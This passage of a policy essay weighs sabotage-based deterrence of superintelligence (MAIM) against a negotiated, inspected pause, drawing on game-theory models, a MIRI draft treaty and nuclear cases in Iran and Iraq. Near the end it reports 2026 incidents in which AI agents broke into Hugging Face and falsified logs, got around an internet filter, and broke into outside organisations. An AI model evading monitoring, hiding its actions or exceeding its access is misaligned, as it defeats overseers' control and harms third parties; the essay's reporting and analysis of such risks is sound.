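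The formula treats the bid as a single gamble, which favors MAIM, because a state that can rebuild can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that rivals would do something more drastic before 14 attempts had failed. They could also say that 14 failed attempts would take a long time, and that they aim only to forestall superintelligence for some years.

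The third case adds a 10% chance that success leads to a loss of control, valued at −1000. The average value of success is now 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000, or −10. A government that believed these numbers would hold back even if nobody threatened it, so the danger of the technology could stop a state from building superintelligence even if sabotage could not.

But holding back is safe only if the rival holds back too. In the last case the rival may be racing, which might bring defeat or a loss of control caused by the rival. The value of restraint falls to −80, and that of a failed bid to −85, because a state with wrecked datacenters also has to live with whatever the rival builds. Success is still worth −10, but that is now much better than the alternatives, so the state races even though it expects the race to turn out badly.

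Some formal models reach similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, although cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI, so we cannot use it to judge whether sabotage might stop both.

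*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a sharper contrast with nuclear war. In its model, leaving aside a fixed cost, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*, where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy and *D* is the damage from retaliation. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the strike must be worth more than *D*, and doubling the damage doubles the value required. In the AGI race, the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to deploy, because waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely if the rival goes ahead.

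MAIM's defenders can reasonably reply that a state able to disable its rival's project has another way to avoid defeat besides racing. If both states have this ability and trust it, the value of restraint need not fall to −80. Threats of sabotage could then make restraint safer as well as racing less attractive. But a state that doubts it can stop its rival will still be tempted to race, so the argument depends on how capable each state is of sabotage.

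Sabotage might also become a routine part of the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game between the United States and China in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation seems possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Mutual sabotage of this kind resembles the tabletop exercises more than a standoff in which nobody dares to begin.

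Abecassis notes that leaders are often averse to risk and might give up a bid for superintelligence that looked worthwhile on average, because they would hate to lose a huge investment or start a conflict. Their caution helps MAIM. But fear of a rival can make leaders reckless, and they may lose support at home if they appear weak. Private companies also do most of the development, and a government may let them continue because it worries that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. Abecassis doubts that either Washington or Beijing would be content with a standoff that might leave it weaker than its rival.

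### Refusing to be deterred

A threatened state could resist instead of giving up or waiting for the attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by hardening its AI projects, concealing their progress, and committing in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination between the two sides, and it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

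The threat of retaliation could deter sabotage long before anyone finished an underground datacenter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took this seriously, they might risk American domination rather than nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja use very similar evidence for the opposite purpose. They observe that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems keen to find out exactly which attacks would provoke one. They offer this as proof that vague threats can deter. But if a vague threat protects the American power grid, a similar one might protect American datacenters, which must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

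Hardening still has the drawbacks that Hendrycks and Khoja stress, above all the time and money it takes. The commenter defending MAIM suggests that a rival could also threaten to maim a large underground datacenter during its construction. The commenter accepts that threatening all-out retaliation is a plausible but destabilising way to subvert MAIM.

Advances in AI could make AI projects harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But better surveillance technology might make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. MAIM might therefore weaken just as AI approached the level it was meant to prevent.

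Some of the RAND critics now recommend resilience as a policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make first strikes part of the system. Mueller and a RAND colleague make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, and they say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress.

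These proposals might make war less likely, but they would also stop MAIM from slowing AI development. If both governments could protect their projects and trusted each other not to attack, neither would have to slow down out of fear of sabotage. Mazarr would accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for societies to adapt. Someone who expects a sudden recursion or a loss of control would be much less reassured by a datacenter that nobody could disable.

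### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney put numbers on the overall argument in December 2025. He assumed that the United States was ahead and China was the saboteur, and estimated three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

1. China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70%).
2. China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
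3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. But the second step already includes the six-month delay, so on his figures the chance of attacks causing such a delay is 42%, whether or not Washington gives in. The 25% is the chance that attacks cause the delay and Washington also backs down, which could prolong the delay.

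Neither number is the probability of a halt. Six months would fall well short of the years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. Delaney considers, as a separate question, whether a MAIM regime could last years or decades without some country attempting a secret breakout, and he thinks the answer depends on verification. He also allows that a sufficiently credible threat might persuade the United States not to race, in which case the delay might not require any attacks.

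The probabilities are one analyst's judgement, and readers of the essay disagreed with them in both directions. One reader put the overall chance at about 60% for milder forms of sabotage, but expected them to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another thought 70% was much too high for the first step. This reader argued that China's technology firms could always assure the country's leaders that the firms were only slightly behind, and that the leaders would not start a war over a danger they found outlandish. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think it is very hard to predict how superintelligence would affect international relations.

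Hendrycks and Khoja give no percentages of their own, but their confidence in MAIM implies higher estimates for all three steps. Even if they are right, MAIM would prevent superintelligence only as long as sabotage still works or the threatened government still fears it.

Abecassis would try to save deterrence by applying it long before anyone could start a recursion. States would threaten to act against the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, and a state that broke the rules would still have a long way to go, so rivals would have more time to stop it. This version of deterrence would forestall advanced AI altogether, so the world would have to wait for some of AI's other benefits.

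## The case for a negotiated pause

Threats against chip factories and datacenters, which Abecassis prefers to threats against a recursion, would stop much the same work as a treaty would. Advocates of a negotiated pause also want an early limit, but they want governments to agree on it, let each other's inspectors in, and keep it until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Their main objection to relying on threats would hold even if sabotage worked well.

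### Why threats are no substitute

In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of its own, which would very likely be the wrong ones. Scher and colleagues, who report that many other experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, think even that would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

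If Barnett and Scher are right about the danger, it matters little which country builds superintelligence. But deterrence restrains a state only as far as another state feels threatened and can respond. They imagine the United States and China credibly promising not to seek dominance over each other. Both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, and either could lose control of it. MAIM's defenders can reply that the fear of a rival losing control is also a motive for sabotage. But a government with that fear should also want to stop its own companies, and MIRI's draft agreement would commit it to doing so.

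Scher and colleagues want the pause to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as any further training. If the system could do AI research, it might also find better algorithms that made up for limits on hardware. They would rather pause too early than too late, because nobody can reliably predict when such abilities will appear. Scher and colleagues admit that this means giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

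Barnett and Scher also point out that a standoff requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. Under an agreement, a company could guard its models as closely as it liked, provided it admitted inspectors.

### First an Off Switch, then a Halt

Barnett and Scher recognise that governments are not ready for a Halt, and mainly ask them to preserve the option by building an Off Switch. It would need ways to find and shut down dangerous projects anywhere in the world, and a clear legal authority to give the order. They think people who doubt the extinction risk could support it too, because the same tools would help against terrorism and other misuse. The Off Switch could allow halts of different lengths, or halts on only some kinds of AI work. A first version might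 operate only within the United States.

A Halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency that had prompted it, such as an AI escaping from its developer. They would then impose a short-term pause of months or years, using their control over chips to stop dangerous work while they prepared the last stage, a longer and more durable moratorium.

Barnett and Scher consider having the United States pause first, which would give time for negotiations and show other countries that it took the danger seriously. This would work only if the United States had a large enough lead. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, there would be very little time to negotiate, and a simultaneous pause looks more realistic.

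Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue with little government interference, much as they do now. Threat of Sabotage is their version of MAIM. They rate each on four risks, including "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime.

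| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, based mainly on their general descriptions of the scenarios. Both authors work for an organisation that wants a halt. Even so, they rate Threat of Sabotage as well as a Halt on misuse and lock-in, and better than the National Project on every risk except misuse and war, where the two tie. They rate the Halt as less likely than Threat of Sabotage to lead to war or loss of control. But they give the Halt only a medium rating for lock-in, and they acknowledge that somebody could abuse the machinery for shutting down AI worldwide.

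Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the Halt's drawbacks, but its low ratings appear to describe a Halt that governments have managed to implement, and this seems to give it an advantage in the comparison. If negotiations failed, one of the other three rows would describe the world instead. Someone who thought a treaty very unlikely could therefore accept every rating in the table and still prefer to work on making deterrence safer.

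Even in Barnett and Scher's view, that work might not be wasted. They think states in a standoff could make it more stable by accepting monitoring and by dismantling some datacenters, which would lengthen breakout times. With enough of these changes, a Threat of Sabotage regime would look much like an Off Switch, which is close to the progression Hendrycks and Khoja hope for.

### What a treaty might contain

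Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles. They offer it as an illustration and expect negotiators to change many of the numbers.

The agreement's executive council could act only if the United States and China, its first two members, agreed. Either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would not sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment for making them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

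A developer planning a training run large enough to need approval but below the main limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025 and developers had released many of them openly. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using today's chatbots.

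Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit. Large datacenters could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the datacenter. If they could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

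**Research.** The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that it bans outright. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

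A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the government give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state taking such action would need credible evidence and would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat an attack within these rules as aggression.

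### Whether a pause would be toothless

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that a moratorium without verification or force would be toothless. That is a good objection to a bare promise, but a much weaker one to the draft agreement, which has both inspectors and a procedure for military strikes.

Advocates of a pause were proposing force before MAIM existed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's 2023 call for airstrikes in which he wanted governments to fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict between nations. His red line was the construction of a cluster of AI chips outside the agreement. That happens much earlier than a recursion, so attackers would have more time to act, but enforcing this red line would also mean bombing some datacenters that might never have produced anything dangerous.

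Some proposals go less far. Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, called in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on developing superintelligence, enforced through export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Export controls could badly damage a forbidden project, since one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But China is building its own supply chain, and sanctions have failed against determined governments before. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The objection that enforcement would be too weak is therefore more serious for Miotti's proposal than for MIRI's.

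*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a treaty would probably need little force. It describes superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Rational states would then need only limited trust to stop, and verification could supply some of it. Similarly, a government that expects success to do it more harm than good holds back without any threat. But this restraint depends on leaders believing in the danger. Scher and colleagues want force available for cases where leaders don't, and mistakenly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a benefit.

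The verification part of the objection is harder to answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that most of the methods it considers are not yet technologically mature and will need a lot of testing. It argues that several imperfect methods could still work well together. The draft agreement relies on inspectors at the datacenters until better technology is ready.

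This kind of inspection between rivals also has some precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest existing treaty may be START, the 1991 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals. START had detailed technical rules and elaborate compliance checks, and Scher and colleagues note that it led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. It is encouraging that two hostile powers accepted this. But chips, like missiles, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and ideas are harder to track, so START is better evidence for the limits on chips than for those on research.

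An enforced pause relies partly on threats, and Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Their draft agreement would make some threats more believable. Abecassis of MIRI doubted that an attacker could reach enough of a rival's scattered hardware, but the draft would gather that hardware into facilities whose locations every inspector knew.

But agreed limits and shared inspections would make the threats more predictable than MAIM's. A government that kept to the limits could use the inspections to prove it, and so might avoid an attack based on a mistake. It would also have consented to the limits and to other members enforcing them. The draft allows attacks on states outside the agreement too, though they would have consented to neither.

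Even between the United States and China, these advantages have limits. Special inspections of suspected sites need the council's agreement, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Perhaps partly for this reason, each would run its own intelligence effort and could take Protective Actions without asking the council first. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker would presumably have a veto there too. In a serious dispute between its two most important members, the agreement could therefore depend on spying and the threat of sabotage, much as MAIM does from the start.

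### Slowing and stopping

Public support for some kind of limit extends beyond MIRI. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. According to Miotti, the statement's supporters included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits, up to a ban.

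People who worry about extinction do not always reach this conclusion. In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not specify how to reduce that risk, and the centre's director, Hendrycks, later proposed MAIM.

The people who want limits also differ over what to limit. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep building more capable models until someone decided that the next one was too close to it, while a pause on frontier development would forbid those steps as well. Ansari, the Democratic member of Congress, has asked for both. The MIRI draft also combines them, because its authors don't think anyone can tell how much further progress would be safe.

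A slowdown is different again because development continues towards superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away at the current pace and that learning to control it will take fifteen. Halving the pace would give researchers enough time, since superintelligence would then be twenty years away, and people would still get better AI in the meantime. But if learning to control it takes thirty years, researchers would be ten years short. A pause that held until they succeeded would work in either case, but people would forgo more of the benefits of better AI, and governments would have to sustain the pause without knowing how long it would last.

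Whether an agreement is a halt or a slowdown depends partly on how governments set the limits. They could turn the draft's training limit into a slowdown by raising it a little every year. It would also become a slowdown by accident if the research restrictions failed.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their agreement, which they present as a possibility, not a recommendation. It begins with joint declarations and early work on verification, and later the United States and China would notify each other before large training runs. These steps would not slow AI development, but they could make a limit easier to negotiate. Miotti wants to move faster because he thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. If so, governments that took the gradual route might agree to stop only after inspection had become impossible.

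## What sabotage and agreements have achieved so far

MAIM's defenders cite Iran as a precedent, while advocates of a pause cite arms control treaties. Iran is the most useful case for comparing the two regimes, because other governments have tried covert sabotage, a negotiated agreement and open bombing to stop its nuclear programme.

### A worm and an agreement in Iran

Uranium for nuclear weapons is typically about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%. Enriching uranium from that level to 60% takes far more work than going from 60% to 90%, so outsiders watch Iran's stockpile of partly enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.

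The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed. In December 2010, David Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, although other experts doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks.

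An AI company might recover faster than Iran did, since it could restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, while Iran had to install new machines. But a rival that was six months behind could use an 18-month delay to catch up, so sabotage on Stuxnet's scale might prevent a monopoly even if it did little to prevent superintelligence.

In 2015 Iran, the United States and five other countries agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which took effect in January 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the agreement capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. It also limited Iran's centrifuges and research, and gave inspectors extra powers to monitor them.

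These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reports official U.S. estimates of two to three months before the agreement and one year under it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, negotiators could realistically aim to make breakout harder and less attractive, but not impossible. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under Obama, later wrote that a year would give other countries time to respond.

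The agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme without halting it, since Iran went on enriching uranium to a low level under inspection. MIRI's draft AI agreement has stricter limits but, like the Iran agreement, is meant to keep breakout time long.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, and about fourteen months later inspectors confirmed that Iran was exceeding some of its limits. Iran later installed more centrifuges than the agreement allowed and enriched uranium to 60%. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in "probably less than one week". The agreement was meant to keep that time at a year or more for at least ten years, but Iran stayed fully within the limits for about three and a half years.

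State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran had started complying with the limits again, breakout would have taken less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. This problem would probably be worse for an AI pause that lapsed and then resumed. Inspectors can count chips and switch them off, but researchers would still know any more efficient training methods they had found during the lapse.

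### What bombing added

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. These attacks put far more centrifuges out of action than Stuxnet had. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), they destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges.

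Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that an early American intelligence assessment put the setback at only a few months. Analysts also measure setbacks differently. American estimates tend to give the time Iran needs to build a weapon it could deliver, while Israeli estimates tend to give the time it needs to build a crude device, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

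American intelligence agencies later estimated a longer delay, of about six months. Before the strikes they thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to unnamed sources in Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). A second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, had not changed the estimate by May. American forces had concentrated on other targets, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

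| Period | Time to enough uranium for one bomb | Time to a finished bomb | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | About a year | Declared nuclear sites |
| Under the agreement | At least a year | About a year | Declared sites, with extra monitoring |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably under a week | 3–6 months | Declared sites, with much of the extra monitoring gone |
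| After those strikes | Unclear | 9–12 months | None of the bombed sites |

These are American estimates from different years, so small differences between them mean little. They measure how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so they do not shrink just because Iran waits.

The strikes left Iran about as far from a finished bomb as it had been under the agreement. The agreement had not lengthened the total time to a bomb, because Iran would have needed about a year to build the rest of the weapon anyway and could have enriched the uranium at the same time. But it increased the time Iran needed to enrich the uranium from a few months to a year, and inspectors were watching the enrichment, so other governments would have had much more warning.

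The strikes stopped enrichment altogether, at least for a while, which the agreement had not done. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed it, and Iran's ambassador to the UN nuclear inspectorate said the same two weeks later. Satellite images from the summer of 2025 had shown no considerable effort to rebuild the main sites, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The setback may also be larger than the official estimates suggest. Israel killed leading nuclear scientists, and Albright told Reuters that this had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. For at least nine months, force stopped the activity that the attackers feared, which is probably the best evidence for MAIM's defenders in the Iranian case.

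But Iran still has its uranium, as far as anyone outside the country knows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the strikes began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency thinks about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) says uranium may also be buried at Fordow, at a tunnel site at Natanz, and at nearby Pickaxe Mountain. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks the material is probably too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials have considered sending troops to retrieve it.

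### What inspectors can see now

The IAEA cannot confirm any of this, because it also lost most of its access as a result of the bombing. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September the two sides agreed on how inspections could resume. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the director general's 2025 statement to the agency's board. Iran cancelled the September agreement the day after that statement, and the war of February 2026 stopped inspections again.

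By June 2026 the UN's nuclear agency had regained access to only one site, the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including four for enrichment, and the agency does not know exactly where one of those four is. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

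The position had barely changed by the end of November. On the 19th the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that his country would not accept being bombed and then being asked for detailed information about its sites (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). On the 29th the head of Iran's nuclear programme said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

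Iran has an obvious interest in blaming the attacks, and it had been cutting back inspectors' access since February 2021, long before the bombing. Still, the agency lost track of the stockpile when the bombing started and has not found it since. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect threats of sabotage to push states towards inspections. They could reply that threats and attacks have different effects, and that Iran accepted the 2015 agreement after years of sanctions, sabotage and talk of air strikes. That is reasonable, but it suggests that sabotage helps inspectors only if it stops short of open war.

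### How far Iran resembles an AI power

Like Iran's uranium stockpile, the weights of a trained model could survive the destruction of the equipment that made them. Weights would be even harder to destroy, because a company can copy them to several places in advance. But a government left with the weights and no datacenters could not run a recursion until it had replaced its chips.

The Iranian case also makes sabotage look better than it should, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and its air defences could not keep the attackers out. Even so, the second war led Iran to choke off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil. China and the United States could do each other far more harm, so each would presumably need a much stronger reason to start bombing.

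Iran is an ambiguous test of deterrence. According to American intelligence, it stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and had not restarted it when the bombing began in 2025. Fear of attack may have helped keep Iran from building a bomb, but it did not stop the country from enriching uranium until it was less than a week from having enough for one. A standoff over AI with a red line at recursion could likewise keep states from crossing the line while letting them come close to it.

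Israel and the United States also bombed Iran without waiting for the clearest possible red line, a public sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. If AI powers acted as early, MAIM would restrain more development than intended, but much less peacefully.

### Iraq, and a treaty without inspectors

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the attack ended that route to making plutonium, which can be used in bombs instead of enriched uranium.

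Scholars dispute whether the attack slowed Iraq's nuclear weapons effort overall. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *International Security* in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French staff and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. In her account, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan, and the bombing persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme to enrich uranium. Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq would otherwise have had a large reactor and years of experience running it, and that the country still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

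Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme had 400 scientists and technicians and had cost $400 million at the time of the attack, and that it grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other experts have challenged much of Hamza's testimony, so these figures are a rough guide at best. The attack also may not have caused the growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb. But nobody disputes that Iraq switched to enrichment, hid the work, and kept most of it secret for a decade. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections imposed on Iraq afterwards ended the programme.

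A government whose AI project came under attack might also respond by spending more and hiding better. Hiding would be harder for it than for Iraq, at least while frontier development needs huge datacenters and chips from very few suppliers. But Iraq began with a small programme that depended on foreign help, while the United States and China already have thousands of researchers and large AI industries. An attack that convinced either of them to treat superintelligence as a national emergency could therefore speed up its development considerably.

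Treaties have failed too. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons, and then expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

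As far as anyone can tell, the treaty did not delay the Soviet programme. It had no inspectors and no agreed way to punish a violator, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a toothless moratorium. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had ended its own programme.

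AI datacenters are much easier to find than germ laboratories, which can look like vaccine plants from the outside. MIRI's draft would also put inspectors in those datacenters from the start, so the Soviet case gives little reason to doubt its limits on chips. It gives more reason to worry about the limits on research, because a small group improving training algorithms would look like any other group of programmers, and outsiders might learn about it only from a defector like Pasechnik. The draft's interviews and its offer of asylum to whistleblowers are a sensible response, although the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before such a defector came forward.

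### Whether MAIM is already in force

There is little public sign that MAIM is already the default regime. No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a frontier AI project to prevent superintelligence, and no such attack is publicly known.

Secret attacks may have happened. Stuxnet had been running for at least a year before outside researchers found it in 2010, and an AI company that discovered sabotage might not disclose it. But sabotage that seriously held back AI should be visible in test results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

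The index does not show how quickly AI would have improved if nobody had feared sabotage. It also covers ordinary improvement, most of which MAIM would allow. Even so, these figures contain no evidence that mutual fear has slowed frontier development in general.

Two leading companies paused some of their work in 2026 because of what their own systems had done, rather than because of sabotage or an agreement. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

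In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post on its security work, it said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

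The companies made these pauses because they feared losing control, not in response to a foreign threat, and none of the pauses was part of an agreement between states. They were weak halts because each covered only one company, which could end it whenever it chose. They do show that a developer can stop a training run at short notice when it is worried enough.

CBS News reported in September that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The columnist Andreas Kluth quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks that Trump sees no reason to slow down while the United States is slightly ahead, and that Beijing sees no way to slow down without losing.

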